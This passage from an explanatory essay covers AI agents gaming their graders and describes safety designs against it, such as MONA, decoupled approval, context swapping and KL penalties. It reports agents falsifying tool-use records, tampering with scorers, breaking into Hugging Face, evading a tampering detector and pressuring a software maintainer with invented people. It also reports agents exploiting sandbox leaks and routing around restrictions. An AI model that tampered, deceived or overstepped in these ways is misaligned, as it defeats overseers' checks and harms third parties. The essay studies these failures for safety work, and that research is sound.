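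Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into the program. Submitting those flags would have earned a perfect score. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this grader, although OpenAI ran no such check.

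The agents tried to tamper by replacing the programs with easier ones, falsifying the records of their own actions and interfering with the grading. They built easier versions of many programs but, as far as METR saw, never managed to substitute them for the originals. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified records of tool use. METR found only small, obvious tests of falsification, but it warns that more skilful attempts would have been harder to detect.

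About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this work. METR used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of them and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't check these labels in detail, and their AI analysts made mistakes elsewhere, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

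In this case, an agent trying only to do the exercise had reason to act differently from one trying to get the score. The first could have stopped or reported that the exercise was impossible. Many of these agents were very confident that their exercise was impossible but kept working to have it marked as solved. They also reasoned about how a grader would read the evidence and invented new ways to deceive it, which goes well beyond repeating a habit such as deleting tests.

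Even so, the incident doesn't prove that the model pursued reward for its own sake. According to the instructions, any approach other than the intended one would fail, which may have made passing the grader part of the goal. The details of how GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model were trained are also not public. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, but it cites an OpenAI presentation according to which agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If runs that used the boards earned more reward, training on whole tasks would have reinforced using them.

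A smaller detail also suggests that training influenced what the agents expected of graders. They worked hard to disguise their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, although a grader with the full transcript could have read both. OpenAI tries to avoid training on a model's reasoning, and METR suggests that the agents may have learned not to worry about graders reading it. The agents might instead have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper or from general knowledge.

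Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. METR found 3–6 cases of an agent considering whether to alert a person, but none of those agents did so.

### Breaking rules to finish the job

A different motive appears in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence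 of harm.

AISI concludes that the agent did this to complete its task. The agent tried to deceive a human reviewer, but that reviewer had no part in scoring it, so the attempt neither exploited nor tampered with the check on its work. No agent attacked AISI's own systems, where one might expect an agent to look if it wanted to change its recorded result.

Errors in some of the prompts led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended limits. These errors don't fully explain their behaviour, because in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed for the intended solution and still went beyond the limits. AISI was also unsure to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

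Anthropic has described milder cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to avoid limits in the tool it used for fetching web pages.

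Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. None of the four categories involves changing a score or a grader, so they fit an agent trying to finish its task. They also fit an agent that cares about its score, because finishing the task is usually the way to get a good one.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than several security incidents it reported in July and September. In those incidents, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. To look for more, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an automated scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious, so serious breaches of this kind are far rarer than cheating on tests.

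Claude uses openings that its developers leave by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, monitors searched recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used. Where Anthropic had used its sandbox tooling, the monitors found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach off-limits outside resources.

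### Did any agent try to secure later reward?

The message board comes closest. Its largest projects aimed to find a general method of cheating that would work for every agent, and some agents gave up their own chances of success to advance them. Agents that were about to finish set up alarms to report on the grader after they had shut down, when they could gain nothing from the reports. Others tried to crash the program they were supposed to attack to find out whether an easier one would replace it, knowing that they would almost certainly fail their task if none did.

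An agent that cared only about its own reward in the current episode would not do this, but one that counted the reward of all its copies might.

There are simpler explanations, however. Many of the volunteers had already seen the calculated flag and believed the grader would disqualify them for it, so they thought they had little to lose. One reasoned that its "own utility" was perhaps already close to zero. Other agents put heavy pressure on those that hesitated. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might have inclined them to help whoever asked.

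Some agents put their own task first. The one that invented the alarms later prepared a riskier version that it thought might also help it pass. It removed this alarm just before submitting its work, after estimating that the alarm could help only if the calculated flag was wrong, which was less than 5% likely, and had a more than 10% chance of spoiling the agent's own result.

The agents that stood to benefit were also mostly running at the same time, and they were trying to pass one benchmark. Cohen's agent, by contrast, would defend its control of the camera indefinitely. METR saw no plan to keep control indefinitely in the material it describes, but its investigation ended with the events of July 13. OpenAI has reported that agents broke into more of its infrastructure after that date.

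Agents in different runs can cooperate for purposes other than controlling how they are scored. In the AISI test, an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents followed the instructions, which helped their runs. AISI describes the aim as solving the challenge.

Anthropic has also published case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Mislabelling a transcript could change how a model is later scored or trained. But Anthropic's examples of such agents' motives include protecting another model and shaping an evaluation, and neither requires an interest in future reward.

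Behaviour can spread to later models without any agent trying to preserve it. MIRI reports that a model OpenAI used to score outputs gave higher marks to text that mentioned creatures such as goblins. Models trained on those scores learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI then used their outputs to train new models, which became fixated on creatures too. Someone who saw only the later models might suspect that the behaviour had been planned. Showing that an agent was securing later reward would require evidence that it expected the effects of its action to outlast the task and acted for that reason.

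Most tests could not produce such evidence. Roth and colleagues, for example, recorded whether an agent opened certain files during one task. Their test would have missed an agent that left something behind for the next task, unless it had opened those files. The lack of a clear case is therefore only weak evidence that current models do not pursue later reward.

### Why do some models cheat so much more than others?

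The loop alone doesn't seem to determine how often agents cheat. Roth and colleagues ran Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in the same scaffold, and GLM-5.2 opened the planted files about twice as often, both without a warning (45% against 23%) and with the vaguest warning (25% against 12%). The gap without a warning is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each ran in their own developer's scaffold, so differences between them could come from either the model or the scaffold.

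Vaid's experiments with agents that could see one another's cheats point the same way, since the models in them also differed widely.

In AISI's test, agents took unauthorised action in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and in 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the nine runs were not independent, because later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. A single agent took most of the unauthorised actions in one sustained effort.

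Some gaps between models in different scaffolds are much wider. With the vaguest warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened Roth and colleagues' planted files about five times as often as Kimi K3, and with the warning about an information leak, more than 20 times as often. The scaffolds might explain part of this, but when Srikanth and colleagues improved the scaffold around a fixed model, its rate of hacking fell by less than half. Scaffolds would need a much larger effect than that to explain these gaps, so most of the difference probably comes from the models, and therefore largely from their training.

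Training on whole tasks may not be the cause, because models also differ in the text they learned from, their general ability and how hard their developers worked to discourage cheating. As Çağatan and Zhao note, the training of leading models typically includes reinforcement learning on code, yet GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the planted files when told not to open solutions or tests. If training on whole tasks does encourage cheating, other parts of a model's development can evidently offset much of the effect, at least in tests with a clear rule. Measuring the effect would require knowing how much of each kind of training the models had, which companies rarely disclose.

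The prompt also affects how often models hack, and the effect varies by model. Compared with no warning, the warning about an information leak cut the rate of hacking by more than 80% in four of the five models Roth and colleagues tested, but the rate rose slightly in the fifth, Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer who adds such a warning to a scaffold is relying on the model having learned to take it seriously.

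Models also don't seem to have a single tendency to cheat that shows up in every test. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. The models cheated on 78–100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and can be passed only by cheating, but at most 2% of the time in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often when a leaked solution was available and least often in ImpossibleBench. Changing the benchmark can therefore affect the measured rate of cheating more than changing the model.

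Studies also define cheating differently. In a study of its own evaluations, AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. This definition would include agents that broke a rule only to finish the task, so a high rate of cheating by this measure need not mean the agents cared much about the score.

A low rate may also mean that a model recognised the test and behaved well because of it. Transluce studied real sessions partly to avoid this problem. But each model in its data had worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, and Zhang warns that comparisons between models are unreliable.

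## Can an agent run for a long time without the incentive?

An agent can run for hundreds of steps without an incentive to tamper if tampering never leads training or the scaffold to favour the action that caused it. Normally it does, because the action alters a check, which then gives a higher score. Researchers have proposed designs that block different steps in this process. All of these designs have drawbacks, and most can stop working after a small change to the scaffold or the training.

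### Where the approval comes from

MONA stops later scores from reinforcing earlier steps. Foresight comes from an overseer's approval, so the agent can work through a long job as long as somebody can judge each step. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step, and approves the step if it would help them.
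2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. The overseer hands the prediction to a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in an accurate simulator, or in the real environment, and bases the approval on the reward they get.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer judges the results.
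6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, and the overseer works out the same values that ordinary training would have used.

The safest method is also the most restrictive, because the agent gets credit only for steps that fit a plan the overseer could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to often be the right choice, since judging a plan is easier than making and executing one. The third can fail even if no one lies. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and bid high because they expect a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was promising.

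From the fourth method on, approval depends on results, so an agent could nudge the overseer into unintentionally completing a hack, much as the loan agent's tone influenced a frozen model. With a perfect simulator, the fifth method creates the same incentives as ordinary training. The sixth method is the same as ordinary training.

A developer can move down this list without changing the horizon. Human judgement is expensive, so an obvious way to save money is to train a model to approve steps similar to those that led to high final scores in past runs. In a post about their paper, Farquhar and colleagues rule out step rewards derived from outcomes. If tampering succeeded in some of the past runs, the approval model would learn to approve of it.

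The scaffold can also restore the incentive. If it runs a MONA-trained agent 100 times and keeps the run with the best test results, it selects for tampering even though the training did not. If a developer later fine-tunes the agent on its most successful runs, the incentive returns to training too, because early steps then earn credit for a later result.

### How big a step, and how many of them

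MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit inside one step. In the test-writing experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. This didn't end up increasing its reward, but only because the scoring penalised long programs.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep each step safely shorter than the agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous. Many tasks divide naturally into steps, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. Long steps may be fine for a weak agent, but a strongly superhuman one could be limited to very short ones.

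In the discussion below the post, Shah considers an agent that operates a computer. Shah would group perhaps 100 actions into a step if each action is only a click, and would let the overseer see the immediate result of each step to avoid silly mistakes. An overseer who approved a click on the wrong link could then approve going back. This seems workable for booking a restaurant table, but a hundred clicks are more than enough to open a test file, change it and save it, and a coding agent can delete the file with one command. Even the shortest practical step leaves room for such tampering, so the overseer has to read what happens within each step.

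Developers can also let the training look a little further ahead. In the earlier notation, the *M*-step version of MONA looks for behaviour that maximises the expected value of

*r*(*i*) + γ*r*(*i*+1) + … + γ^*M* *r*(*i*+*M*) + *A*(*i*+*M*+1)

The formula counts rewards up to *M* steps ahead and uses the overseer's approval in place of everything after that. Later rewards therefore have no influence, whereas with a discount alone their influence would fade gradually.

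In the earlier example, where honest work earns 0.6 per step, honest work still earns more than altering the check when γ and *M* are both 1. When *M* is 2, altering the check earns 2.0 and honest work earns 1.8. The agent then has an incentive to tamper unless the overseer's approval at the end is more than 0.2 higher for the honest agent. An overseer who can't tell that the check has been altered won't give the honest agent that extra approval.

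A longer horizon can make up for a poor overseer. In the blocked-camera grid, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's approval and found that the agent needed to look further ahead to do its job well. Even with large errors, there was a horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking. But they knew which behaviour counted as hacking, and a developer looking for the right horizon in a real task might not.

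### Scoring an action the agent didn't take

Under MONA, an agent can still gain by corrupting the approval for its current step. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to remove this incentive too. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other, and training reinforces only the one it asked about. If the action it carries out corrupts the approval, the benefit goes to the other action, which was drawn independently.

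Suppose the overseer gives a score of 0.6 for honest work and 0 for altering the check. Altering the check adds 1 to whatever score the system records at that moment. The agent currently takes each action half the time.

| | Average score recorded for honest work | Average score recorded for altering the check |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer scores the action the agent takes | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| The overseer scores a separately drawn action | 1.1 | 0.5 |

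In the second row, tampering raises both averages by 0.5, so honest work keeps its lead of 0.6. The general proof works the same way. If the recorded score is the true approval plus an amount *c* that doesn't depend on the question, *c* pushes up the probability of every action the agent might ask about. Those probabilities must add up to 1, so the pushes cancel out on average.

Uesato and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the agent's score, and the agent can push the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded score ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

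| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary training with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training on the true reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that agents with nothing to gain disturb the blocks at a rate of about 6%. One-step approval alone removed most of the tampering, and adding decoupling removed the rest. Agents trained with one-step approval alone never went looking for the blocks, but moved them if they were on the way to the apples.

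The comparison with ordinary training makes both approval methods look better than they are. Their overseer was a program that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so its approval contained much of the solution. The comparison between the two approval methods is fairer because both used that overseer.

The method depends on tampering raising every score equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. The exception they name is a "self-aggrandizing" action, which raises the score only for questions about itself. A coding agent could do this by editing its grader to give high scores to edits to the grader. If the agent instead deletes all the tests and every program then gets full marks, the scores carry no information, so the agent stops learning but isn't drawn towards tampering in particular.

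Decoupling also makes the overseer's job harder, because they have to judge actions whose results nobody will see. And it protects only the approval, so a developer who adds a reward for the final test result brings back the incentive to alter the tests.

### Moving agents between environments

Neither kind of approval prevents an outer loop from selecting agents that benefit from their own earlier moves. Krueger and colleagues designed context swapping to address this problem. They train several learners, each in its own copy of an environment, and move every learner to the next copy after each step. If a learner gives up reward now to improve its surroundings, the benefit goes to the rival that takes its place. If there are more copies than steps between rounds of selection, the outer loop compares the learners' scores before any of them returns to a copy it has improved.

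In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without an outer loop. The worst exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated with their later selves up to 20% of the time. Swapping also worked on Q-learning, which has no outer loop. Without it, 10 of 30 runs ended with the agent mostly cooperating, and with it none did.

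Swapping failed in the simulated news recommender. When Krueger and colleagues combined it with population-based training, readers' interests and the mix of readers shifted about as much as they did without swapping. Without population-based training, swapping mainly hampered learning. They suggest that the copies become different from one another, so the best recommendations for one group of readers are no longer the best for another.

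Software projects diverge in the same way. An agent that moved to another project after every step would also need notes from its predecessor, which would slow the work and give the agents a way to influence one another. And swapping can't break the correlation if all the agents are copies of one model, because an agent that tends to rig tests will then tend to find tests its predecessor rigged wherever it goes.

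### Shutting the agent in a room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, describes an agent that can plan over a whole episode but is cut off from the outside world. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It writes text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and every remaining step earns zero. The agent's text can affect the outside world only after its rewards for the episode are fixed, so it gains nothing by seizing power there.

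The agent might still believe that its reward is the number the computer's memory holds later, rather than the number the operator types. It would then make sense for the agent to trick the operator into leaving the room and then starting a process that changes the stored number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit everything the agent has seen, as in Cohen's example of the box and the camera.

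The design therefore penalises models of the world that need a lot of memory during an episode. A model that uses *ℓ* cells of memory in that time starts with a weight proportional to β^*ℓ*, where β lies between 0 and 1. To predict a reward that depends on events outside the room, a model has to track the outside world as well as the room, which should take more memory. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that accurate but harmful models need more memory, and it gives no guarantee about the period before the agent settles.

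The agent could also deceive the operator with a convincing but wrong answer, or try blackmail. The closing pages of *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* treat deception as a fault that people can find and fix over later episodes. Blackmail is more serious, but the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat a threat by doing nothing after leaving.

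The algorithm itself is far too demanding to run because it has to consider an enormous range of possible worlds, but developers already use a rough version of the room when they run agents in sandboxes. A sandbox weakens the incentive to secure reward by acting outside it. It doesn't protect a test file inside it, so the developer has to score the work with a copy of the tests kept elsewhere.

The protection ends if the agent gets an internet connection, or if someone scores the work the next day and uses that score for training. Real sandboxes also leak, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A fully sealed room would rule out most of what people want agents for, such as searching the web or running a business. A week-long task would also keep the operator inside for a week.

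### Charging for departures from imitation

The usual penalty for departing from the original imitator leaves the incentive in place but makes acting on it more expensive. For a policy π and an imitator β (no relation to the memory penalty), its size is the average, over what π does, of

log(π's probability for the behaviour / β's probability for it)

If the imitator would delete a failing test in 1% of attempts, a policy that always deletes it, but otherwise writes as the imitator would, diverges from the imitator by log(100), or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Programmers sometimes disable tests, so this divergence would be small even if the imitator copied them perfectly.

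A policy's KL divergence from a predictor of human behaviour can also be small when the policy does things no person would do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues consider a program that predicts human behaviour until some unprecedented event and then switches to maximising reward. Until the event happens, its predictions are identical to those of a program that always predicts human behaviour, so no amount of data can distinguish the two. If describing the event and the goal makes the switching program 20 bits longer, an ideal predictor gives it about a millionth of the weight of the human one. A policy can then copy the reward-maximising behaviour with a one-off increase in KL divergence of about 14 nats.

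Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the language model Mixtral shows the same pattern on a small scale. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. It was allowed a total departure of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. It learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and the program that scored the replies gave an empty one a neutral 0.5. Most of the departure came at the start, and staying silent after that added very little.

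Ten nats corresponds to something the imitator would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence. In 89% of transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's.

The penalty is easier to overcome in a longer run because small departures add up. An average departure of 0.01 nats per token comes to 1,000 nats over 100,000 tokens, far more than the silent teacher needed. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total departure. When they lengthened the conversation and kept the total fixed, the teacher was silent at least as often as before.

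One proposal is to replace the ordinary imitator with the cautious one that asks for help. The cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of the person that it still treats as plausible. Suppose three such models put the chance that the person would delete the test at 2%, 1% and zero. The cautious imitator gives it zero, so a policy with any finite limit on its divergence from the imitator can't delete the test. The probability left over after adding up all the actions is the chance of asking a person. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, a policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the real person.

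This should work against any behaviour the person never shows, but it can't rule out habits the person has. The agent will sometimes have to stop and wait for an answer, and nobody yet has a practical way to build the cautious imitator. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to people limits how far an agent can surpass them, and they describe the result as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

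### A predictor that explains instead of acting

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving up both reward-seeking and imitation. Its Scientist AI would have one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train it on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on its effects on the world, so it could not score better by changing the world to fit its predictions. To guard against self-fulfilling forecasts, people could ask what would happen in a world where the system doesn't exist or has no influence. A prediction about an election, for example, would leave out the effect of publishing the prediction.

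A Scientist AI's training objective should have a single best solution, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect a Scientist AI to become safer as it grows, and reward-maximising agents to become more dangerous. The paper sets out a research plan, and researchers still have to show that a trained system would approach that solution in practice.

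A scaffold can turn even an honest predictor into an agent that tampers, as the predictor loop did. Asking about a world without the predictor wouldn't prevent this, because the altered tests would pass in that world too.

Bengio and colleagues discuss using their predictor, the Scientist AI, as a guardrail for an agent. The agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of various kinds of harm, and the system blocks the action if the risk is above a limit people have set. They present this as a practical way to manage risk if society builds powerful agents anyway. The guardrail can block the agent's actions, but it doesn't remove whatever incentive the agent's training gave it.

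A scaffold that requests new plans until one passes will select for plans whose danger the guardrail underestimates, as with the plan-grading model that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest. Training the agent against the guardrail would be worse. Uesato and colleagues tried something similar with their tampering detector, which had caught every case of tampering by an agent trained without it. An agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without the detector ending the episode. A Scientist AI should be much harder to fool than that small network, but the agent would have the same incentive to fool it.

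### What a safer agent costs

In theory, one-step training need not reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect approval, MONA finds behaviour that earns as much as any agent could. If the approval comes from an expert's estimates of how well the expert would do after each step, MONA earns at least as much as a perfect copy of the expert. But MONA can lose performance when the overseer doesn't know that an action is good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have marked it down, and a MONA agent would probably never have learned it.

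*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) gives an idea of how much an agent can lose by looking only at the next step. It tested agents on questions that require following several links through a network of facts, changing only the planning method. Accuracy fell rapidly as the number of links grew, mainly because agents committed early to steps that scored well at the time but did not lead to the answer. An overseer whose approval is meant to replace planning has to foresee which steps will fail in this way.

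Judging every step is also a lot of work. If developers train on 1,000 coding tasks, with eight attempts at each and 64 turns per attempt, they need 512,000 judgements to approve each step. Training on the final result needs 8,000 runs of a test suite, which take very little work. Developers could have a model make the judgements, but the agent might then learn to write steps that mislead that model.

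Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for present systems. They think developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking, and they would improve monitoring first. They make an exception for cases where even rare disguised failures would be intolerable and nobody fully trusts the monitor. Their example is an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware. A simple scanner might catch the malicious code, but an agent trained against the scanner in the ordinary way could learn to evade it by compressing the code. Under MONA, the agent would gain nothing from compressing the code unless the overseer thought doing so was useful.

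This advice dates from 2025 and looks weaker since the attack on Hugging Face. The exception may now cover a good deal of ordinary work on advanced agents.

However, Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems which only advise people will be unable to compete with systems that act. Agents are faster because nobody has to approve each action. They can also become better at thinking, since a system that learns to choose actions can learn which data to study, which tools to use and how long to work on a problem. Bengio and colleagues dispute part of this, arguing that a predictor's probabilities are enough to design good experiments without training an agent by reinforcement. Even if they are right about science, a company that wants its software repaired overnight still has a reason to buy an agent.

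Recent research on training agents mostly fits Branwen's prediction. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) lists games, web navigation, online research and software engineering among the long tasks researchers now use to train agents with reinforcement learning. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports gains from a method that passes credit from later turns to earlier ones, which MONA prevents.

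However, feedback on single steps can improve performance. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes training that scores an agent on both its final result and how much uncertainty its summaries leave, which consistently beat training on outcomes alone. This is some encouragement for step-by-step training, but the extra score is not an overseer's approval. Because the final result still counts, an agent trained this way could still gain by rigging the final check.

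Branwen's argument is strongest when the check is accurate, because an agent that earns more reward then does better work. If the agent can influence the check, a higher score may not be worth paying for. In MONA's test-writing experiment, a buyer with good tests of their own would have chosen the MONA agent, but a buyer who relied on each agent's own tests would have chosen the agent that wrote easy ones.
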